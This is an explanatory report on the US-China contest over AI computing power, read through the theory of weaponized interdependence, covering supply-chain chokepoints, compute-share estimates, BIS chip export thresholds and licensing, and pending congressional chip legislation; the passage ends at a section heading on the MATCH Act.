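# Computing power and cyber contests between China and the United States under weaponized interdependence

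## How control of network hubs becomes power, and who controls the hubs of AI

China and the United States compete over artificial intelligence (AI) while depending on many of the same suppliers. American companies design the chips that developers in both countries want, and a Taiwanese company makes them using Dutch machines and South Korean memory. Chinese refineries process many of the minerals used to make the chips. Each government controls some points in this shared system and has used them to deny the other goods and technology or to monitor it. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Chinese government has since restricted exports of minerals and technology. Both governments keep some of the other country's equipment out of sensitive networks, and state hackers on both sides work through the networks the two countries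 still share.

Political scientists use the term "weaponized interdependence" for the use of a central position in a shared economic network to coerce or watch others who depend on it. It comes from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* in *International Security*. The article is mostly about banks and the internet and has only a few lines on chips, so how well their theory fits AI needs to be checked stage by stage.

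### From network to lever

Farrell and Newman begin with how networks grow. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, and even a slight tendency of this kind eventually leaves a few nodes with many ties and most with few. A service also becomes more useful to each member as others join, which is why people stay on a social network they dislike. Firms in the middle learn from the traffic that passes through them, and that attracts more partners. The best-connected nodes become hubs, which are firms, places or systems through which much of a network's traffic or supply must pass.

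Hubs can form without anyone intending it. Companies centralize because it is cheaper, and once a hub exists, a member that leaves on its own usually ends up worse off. Farrell and Newman saw power concentrating in global networks, whereas earlier liberal theorists had expected the gaps in those networks to fill and power to spread out. They also saw that a disproportionate number of hubs fell under American law because the last wave of globalization coincided with American and Western leadership in the key industries.

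A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The state can also shut others out, which is the chokepoint effect. Britain had some of both powers before the First World War. It was at the center of world trade, finance and insurance, so its planners knew where strategic goods were going. It also drew up plans to use its near-monopoly of communications to disrupt enemy economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

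A state can get either effect from a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions (laws, agencies, political permission) that let it give the hub orders. A state with jurisdiction but only some of these institutions may get one effect without the other. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together.

SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions, shows how a network hub develops. Banks once sent these instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. When First National City Bank of New York built its own replacement, other American and European banks worried about depending on a competitor. They founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973 and put it near Brussels to avoid the rivalry between New York and London. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By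 2016, it had become the hub for bank messaging, carrying more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked for SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas that were much harder to refuse, partly because SWIFT kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the data to trace terrorist money. SWIFT became a chokepoint in March 2012, when the European Union, under American pressure and with its own worries about Iran's nuclear program, banned messaging services to sanctioned Iranian banks and SWIFT disconnected them. Reconnection then became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks. Although SWIFT is headquartered in the EU, Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have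 acted alone, because its decision-making is fragmented and it has no counterpart to the Treasury office that runs American sanctions.

The US government used the internet's hubs to gather intelligence but not to cut other countries off. Engineers had conceived the network without a center, but by the 2010s about 300 cables carried 97% of intercontinental traffic, and a handful of companies in the United States handled a huge share of the world's data. American intelligence agencies collected data from those companies and cables on a large scale. The government had few legal means of ordering technology companies to cut anyone off, and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests.

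The comparison is useful because the United States had the same market and army in both cases, so their size cannot explain the difference. But it is weaker evidence than it looks. Farrell and Newman call it a plausibility probe, and they chose the two cases themselves. In the internet case, the government had neither the means nor the wish to use the chokepoint, so it is impossible to tell which of the two held it back. In the SWIFT case, the theory led them to expect that the United States and its allies could use the chokepoint only if they agreed. But in 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, American threats against SWIFT were enough to make it remove key Iranian institutions, even though the EU opposed a new cutoff.

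Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes a country's sensitivity to a cutoff from its vulnerability. A country is sensitive if the cutoff hurts before it has had time to change anything, and vulnerable if the cutoff still hurts after it has done what it can, such as finding other suppliers, building its own industry or learning to manage with less. Two countries might import the same share of their oil and feel the same price shock, but only the one with untapped oil at home will recover. When one side is much less vulnerable, the interdependence is asymmetric, and that side can threaten the other.

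Daniel Drezner argues in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that networks make such asymmetry last longer, because a country can replace a single trading partner more easily than it can leave a system that everyone else uses. In the contest over AI, hardly anyone doubts that Chinese developers are sensitive to the loss of American chips, but there is disagreement about how vulnerable they are.

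### What AI runs on

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes it as the specialized chips, data centers and technical infrastructure behind advanced AI (CNAS, 2025). Training creates a model. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For the largest models, this occupies many thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Each answer takes little compute compared with training, but a popular service produces billions of them. Developers also need compute to test research ideas before committing to a large training run.

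AI chips, most of them graphics processors or similar chips, perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Analysts often count them in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that it had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware, and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use.

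Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. They send the design to a foundry, a factory that manufactures chips for other firms. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers by lithography, which uses light to project patterns far finer than a hair. Another step, packaging, joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data quickly, because a fast processor would otherwise be idle much of the time.

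Instead of owning hardware, a developer can rent chips in someone else's data center and use them over a network, which is called cloud rental. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI therefore distinguishes between how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the compute they use.

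Renting out computing power also gives a government more control than selling chips does. A chip already in Shenzhen keeps working whatever its maker's government decides, but a cloud company knows who its customers are and can close their accounts within hours. A government with authority over the company can therefore use both the panopticon and chokepoint effects, much as happened with SWIFT.

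| Stage | Leading firms | Where they are based | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral processing | Chinese refiners | China | Dominant in rare earths, gallium and germanium |
| Wafers and chipmaking chemicals | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR | Japan | Imports many advanced grades |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Smaller domestic suppliers |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Domestic makers trail well behind |
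| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Growing domestic suppliers |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei leads at home |
| Foundry and packaging | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | SMIC makes Huawei's chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Short supply limits chip output |
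| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | United States | Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent serve the home market |
| Demand for chips and machines | Chinese chipmakers and internet companies | China | A market foreign suppliers do not want to lose |

Of the American-controlled hubs in the table, chip design is the most lopsided. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, and estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei together account for the vast majority. For memory, the best figure at hand comes from an investor, Wing VC. Its *China's Open-Weight Takeover* puts Huawei's 2026 output at roughly 250,000 to 300,000 packages of its 910C class and attributes that limit to memory, since SMIC could supply more processors.

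Much of the American position in this table depends on foreign firms. The lithography machines are Dutch, the leading foundry is Taiwanese and most of the HBM is Korean. These firms use American software, parts and tools, which lets the US government restrict their sales under the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the US government has strong institutions but only indirect jurisdiction over several hubs. China is strong at the two ends of the supply chain, as a supplier of minerals and as a market for the finished products.

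Watching a hub can reveal a lot about the whole network. For example, nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can estimate who is acquiring the world's AI compute largely from customs records.

### The 90 percent estimate

The most often repeated figure is that the United States and China control 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026) used it to divide the world into producer states and dependent states. The figure came from CNAS, which published an index of government-backed AI projects in April 2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* more carefully says that 90% of that computing power is located in the two countries, not that they control it.

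Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance was in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) cites Epoch AI in a footnote for these shares, and its own methodology excludes American and Chinese projects. The estimate draws on data from Pilz and colleagues, who collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers. They estimate that their data cover 10–20% of world capacity, though they think the split between countries is broadly representative. They counted machines by location and warned that a machine's location does not show who uses it.

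The 90% figure describes the location of a sample of machines in early 2025. Later estimates put the two countries' combined share somewhat lower and the gap between them wider. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report from October (何, 2026), Epoch AI found that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of what came on the market in the first half of 2026. China's share was about 10%, or 18% by number of chips, but many of those chips were weaker models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented and smuggled chips and estimates China's share at about an eighth of the world total, with a wide margin of error.

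Other figures measure different things. Deloitte cites an Oxford Internet Institute finding that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of AI compute, wherever the hardware is located. The CNAS figure is also 90%, but it measures a different quantity, so the Oxford finding does not confirm it. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan put the United States' share at 46% and China's at 21%, but Wu was speaking of computing capacity in general.

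In estimates of AI compute by country, the United States has at least five times as much as China. For a contest between the two, that gap matters more than their combined share of 90%, which hides it. The combined share matters more to other countries. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cites the American share of 75% and the Chinese share of 15% in describing those countries as caught in a web of weaponized interdependence.

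Many of those countries are trying to escape this dependence. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Farrell and Newman predicted that states fearing a cutoff would react this way. The projects have not reduced the dependence much. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks, and a government that builds a national data center to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips. Brookings (2026) similarly concludes that no country can separate itself entirely from the supply chains, research and data that AI depends on.

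### Can a supply chain be a weapon?

SWIFT can disconnect a bank by changing an entry in a system, but chips and machines are physical goods, which is one reason to doubt that the theory of weaponized interdependence applies to them. *The Illusion of Controls*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs in 2023, three months after the American controls of October 2022, used semiconductors as its example of how hard it is for countries to weaponize supply chains.

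Control over chokepoints has limits. Buyers who expect controls can stockpile, and equipment that has already arrived keeps running. Buyers who cannot get the best chip can use more of the second-best. The firms at the chokepoints are often Dutch, Taiwanese, Korean or Japanese. They lose revenue when they stop selling to China, and their governments do not always share Washington's view of the danger. Farrell and Newman also exclude from their argument goods that many suppliers can provide, such as oil, whose market is too diversified to have a single point of control.

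The critical parts of the AI supply chain are very different from the oil market. Drezner observes that newcomers are generally less able to disrupt technologies with massive fixed costs, and few industries have higher fixed costs than advanced chipmaking, where a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on decades of know-how. Stockpiles also age quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a system that matches the leader today would have 40% of the leader's performance after one year and 16% after two. Substitutes are in short supply. An estimate on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page puts Huawei's AI compute production at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

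The objection therefore seems right about speed and allies. A chip cutoff lets some chips through, works slowly and needs the cooperation of other governments, unlike the pressure on SWIFT in 2018. The objection seems wrong about substitutes, at least for the next few years and at the stages where one to three firms hold the market. The longer-term balance is harder to judge, because every use of a chokepoint gives its target a reason to develop alternatives. China withheld rare-earth exports from Japan during a dispute in 2010 and appeared to get its way, but Drezner judges that this weakened China's leverage in the long term. Farrell and Newman saw a similar reaction starting in China, whose government began a major reconsideration of its reliance on foreign chips after the US government cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018.

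In 2019 Farrell and Newman described weaponized interdependence as a privilege of the United States, the European Union and, "increasingly," China. *The Weaponized World Economy*, their 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, drops that qualification. They date the change to the "framework deal" that Washington announced with China in June 2025, after Chinese controls on rare earths had begun to disrupt foreign factories. They write that the US government had used chokepoints in finance, information and technology on its own terms for more than two decades, but now has to defend American interests against other powers with chokepoints of their own.

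## How US rules decide which AI chips China may buy

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many of them reach their buyers without entering the United States. The US government can still stop a sale to China, because the seller needs an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps a list of controlled goods and decides applications to export them. It reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial," which means the applicant can expect a refusal.

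Whether a chip is on the list depends on a few numbers from its data sheet, so Nvidia can design chips that fall just below the limits. It has done so repeatedly since 2022, and BIS has responded by changing the limits.

### The numbers on the data sheet

BIS relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because BIS counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Data sheets already do the same, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

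Nvidia often assumes in its headline figures that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which the chip can skip. BIS does not count the speed gained by skipping them. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100, or 1,979 trillion without skipping zeros. Multiplying the lower figure by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

A chip's performance density is its TPP divided by the area of its processor silicon in square millimeters. The H100 has 814 square millimeters of processor silicon, so its performance density is 19.4.

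In October 2022 BIS required a license for chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The two figures closely match Nvidia's A100, which had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. BIS included link speed because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. Nvidia responded by slowing the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s and selling the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 was legal to sell because its links were below the limit, even though its TPP was more than three times the threshold.

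Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rules of October 2023 dropped the test of links. A data-center chip now needed a license for China if it met any of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

The density tests stop buyers from assembling a large system out of many small chips. Nvidia's L4, a small card for running models, has a TPP of about 1,940, so eight of them nearly match the TPP of one H100. Dividing the L4's TPP by its silicon area of about 294 square millimeters gives a density of 6.6, which is high enough to require a license.

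The table applies the rules to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, and its area is approximate. The last column uses the criteria that BIS introduced in January 2026 for case-by-case review, which are a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links (GB/s) | License under October 2022 thresholds? | License under October 2023 thresholds? | Below January 2026 ceilings? |
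|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 | No | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 | No | No | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 22.5 | 8,000 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is just under the 3.2 threshold. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but faster memory.

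### Why the H20 was still useful

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each one. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers occupies 70 gigabytes. An H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read it all and less than half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so the processor spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. This limits the H20 to about 57 tokens per second for a single user. The H100 has slower memory and is limited to about 48.

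The H100 regains its advantage when many people use the model at once, because one reading of the parameters can then serve all of them. In the same idealized calculation, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at nearly 300. Training and reading long prompts also require mostly arithmetic, and there the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast. Long conversations favor the H20, because the chip must also repeatedly read stored data about the earlier text. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training much more than the use of finished models, just before developers began building models that generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

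The rules also drew complaints about their complexity. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand them, and that other companies would either break them unknowingly or refuse legal sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. It also rejected a longer delay before the rules took effect, arguing that six extra months in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

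### Foreign factories and named buyers

The foreign direct product rule lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate sales between non-American companies. The best-known example is its use against Huawei in 2020. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed processors in China, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Because TSMC used American chipmaking equipment, BIS could require a license for the finished chips, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. BIS wrote a version of the rule for advanced AI chips in 2022. In 2023 it extended that version from China to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China. It also began requiring licenses for sales to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate.

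The Entity List names buyers that may receive controlled goods only under license, even if a chip is below every threshold. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that develops language models, and said that its research helped modernize the Chinese military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

### The Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend this system to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were still denied them. Most countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, were in the middle tier. Each could import chips with a combined TPP of about 790 million through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Small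 orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, did not count toward this cap. Cloud companies that met security standards could build beyond it if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and the 18 partner countries. The rule also covered the trained parameters, or weights, of the most powerful models.

The caps were meant to stop Chinese companies from using third countries to obtain chips they could not buy directly. By imposing them, the United States also showed about 120 governments that it did not fully trust them. Nvidia and several of those governments objected. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and damaged relations with the countries in the middle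 tier. The change left direct sales to China as restricted as before, but it removed the caps on countries where Chinese companies could rent chips.

### From a ban on the H20 to a share of the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration closed the gap in the rules that had let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. BIS told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a license because of its memory and link speeds. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

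The ban lasted three months. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the ban, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licenses. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control statute forbids charging fees for license applications. The arrangement was hardly tested, because Chinese authorities were by then discouraging purchases. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

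Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200, which was a more defensible way to collect the money than its previous approach. BIS requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country first, and the government collects the tariff when they do.

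### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below the two ceilings in the table. The TPP ceiling is just above the score of AMD's MI325X, which is about 20,900. BIS names that chip and the H200 as examples of eligible chips. In its summary, BIS limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States, which should discourage companies from designing another chip specifically for China.

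To qualify, an exporter has to:

1. report how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers, give the chip's main specifications and explain any changes to them since launch
2. show that the sale will delay no order from an American customer and divert no foundry capacity from chips meant for the United States
3. show that exports of the chip to China and Macau will amount to no more than half of what American customers have received, measured in TPP since the chip's US launch
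4. confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no sanctioned or Entity List organization will take part in the sale or use the chips remotely
5. submit a description of how the recipient screens its customers
6. list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places
7. verify, if the recipient rents out computing power, that it will not pass on weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or give barred organizations access to models trained on them
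8. describe the physical security of the site
9. have an independent American laboratory test every shipment, although the laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip

The third condition is looser than it looks because every H200 delivered to an American customer since the chip went on sale in 2024 raises the limit for China. China's allowance can therefore still be large even as American buyers switch from the H200 to Blackwell.

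BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from other countries and for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. As written, the rules therefore give a Chinese company a better chance of a license for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

The conditions give the US government information that a ban would not. An applicant has to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who will use the chips, how the recipient screens customers and how it guards its building. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the chokepoint has also become a source of information. But much of that information comes from the buyer through the seller, and both want the sale to go through. BIS promises to check the "relevant elements" routinely. If it finds a false statement after delivery, it can only punish the exporter and refuse further licenses.

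### Licenses and deliveries in 2026

In the first half of the year, BIS approved the sale of far more H200 chips to China than Nvidia delivered. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. By July more buyers had licenses, but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

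The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, arrived in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the American licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. That condition is hard to reconcile with the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad, although BIS can approve licenses despite the presumption. The Chinese government was also approving imports case by case, so a sale needed permission from both governments.

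Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the chips cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Wing VC's estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026 is only about three times as many, and Huawei's 910C is slower than an H200. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume. Nvidia left licensed sales to China out of its next quarterly forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

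### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In three years, BIS and the White House had banned chips, allowed them again and changed the price, mostly without a vote in Congress. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed a bill in December 2025, shortly after Trump's decision on the H200. It would give Congress the kind of oversight over chips at or above the level of the H20 that it has over arms sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025).

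The original text of the US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) copied the October 2023 thresholds and added limits on memory and link speeds. Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s would be enough to trigger them, and the H20 has nearly three times that. BIS would have to send Congress each license application for China or another "country of concern," with the quantity, buyer and conditions, at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would also have to certify that the chips would not help the other country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber forces, reduce supply for Americans or shrink the American lead in installed computing power. The bill would end all existing licenses and require BIS to refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration gave Congress a strategy on chip exports.

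Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, so a president who wanted the sale could usually get it, though only after a public argument.

The same bill would order an intelligence assessment of whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips. Supporters of H200 sales argue that China would, or at least that Chinese developers would keep depending on American technology. But the bill would suspend sales before the assessment was finished.

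A Senate version followed in April 2026 with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Mast offered a longer text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which often carries measures that would stall on their own. This text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), added a class of "restricted" chips that BIS could never license for China. The class would include any chip with a TPP of at least 21,000, any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21, and any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, that exceeded the lower 2023 thresholds.

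These extra tests were aimed at the next chip like the H20. In August 2025 Trump had said that he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. Half a B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000 and memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, both below the January ceilings. But the June text would have banned it both for its density, which would still be about 22.5, and for being a new product.

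In July the bill's supporters got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill, along with the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking exported chips. Negotiators cut a two-year ban on Blackwell-class sales to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that the Chinese government called the measures a threat to global supply chains. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill for an unrelated reason, the war with Iran and its cost, and the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

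On December 8, House Republicans released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which includes all three chip measures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, said the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make BIS require licenses for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

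For weaker chips such as the H200, the final version appears milder than Mast's original. According to a summary by its Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), BIS would have to approve each export individually and certify to Congress that the sale would not hurt American supply, break the rules on end users or give unauthorized parties remote access. The January rule already sets largely the same conditions, but BIS could no longer drop them on its own. Banks's summary mentions no joint resolution, so Congress may be informed of sales without gaining a right to object to them.

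Support for the package grew in early December, when Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, testified to Congress. Lawmakers questioned him about the diversion of chips to China and about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US prosecutors are investigating and that denies wrongdoing. The House could vote in the week of December 8, and Congress was likely to pass the controls within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill. That act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips, and BIS then adopted the idea as the second condition of its January rule.

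## Controls on chipmaking and China's effort to make its own AI chips

If the US government blocks the sale of a chip to China, a Chinese company can try to make a similar one, but its success depends on machines, software and memory that only a few foreign firms supply. A chipmaking machine can produce chips for a decade or more, and the engineers who run it learn to make better ones, whereas a chip adds a fixed amount of computing power and is outdated within a few years. Selling China the machine can therefore help it more than selling it the chips.

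Controls on machines also take longer to work, because Chinese factories stocked up as the rules tightened. In early 2024, Chinese customers accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales.

### Where Chinese chipmakers depend on others

Engineers use design software to turn a circuit design into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The US government has jurisdiction over the leading suppliers, Synopsys and Cadence, and over Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in Oregon. Since 2022 BIS has required licenses to sell China the software for designing the newest type of transistor. In May 2025 it told all three companies that they needed licenses for much more of their software, and they stopped selling it in China. BIS withdrew this requirement in July under that summer's trade deal. Customers unlock the software with keys that expire, so a ban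 on it takes effect sooner than a ban on chipmaking machines.

Lithography machines are the hardest to replace. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths. The best of these are immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The Dutch government has required licenses for the more advanced immersion machines since 2023. The Japanese government controls sales by ASML's main competitors, Nikon and Canon.

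A factory with only DUV machines can still print very small features by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Each exposure takes time and must align with the others to within a few nanometers. The method also requires more deposition, which adds thin films to the wafer, and more etching, which cuts the pattern into them. The US government controls exports of deposition and etching tools by Applied Materials and Lam Research, and the Japanese government controls those by Tokyo Electron. Both governments restrict tools for the most advanced chips and allow sales of many other tools.

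The South Korean and Taiwanese governments have direct jurisdiction over most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but the United States imposes the main restrictions on China through its foreign direct product rule.

### The December 2024 rule and the duties of foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and extended those on chipmaking equipment. BIS divides an HBM stack's bandwidth by its area and requires an export license above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, a threshold that every type of HBM then in production exceeded. The rule also treats a software key like the program it unlocks, so a Chinese designer cannot get around a ban by renewing an old software license.

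BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking machines that contain a chip made with American technology. Nearly every chip factory uses American tools, so almost any modern machine contains such a chip. BIS exempted 33 countries from this part of the rule, including the Netherlands and Japan, and relied on their governments to impose their own controls. The rule therefore mattered most for toolmakers in countries such as South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia.

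In 2024 a teardown found TSMC silicon in a Huawei AI chip, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that denied doing any business with Huawei. After this discovery, BIS told foundries in January 2025 to presume that any processor made on a 16-nanometer or finer process was a restricted AI chip, unless BIS had approved its designer. A foundry or packaging company could overcome the presumption by, for example, showing that the finished package had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). BIS included packaging companies because a designer could order several small pieces of silicon and have them joined later.

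The rule of November 2026 narrowed these options, and a transistor count can no longer clear every customer's chip. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the options left for an unapproved designer's chip depend on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

### What the MATCH Act would require of allies

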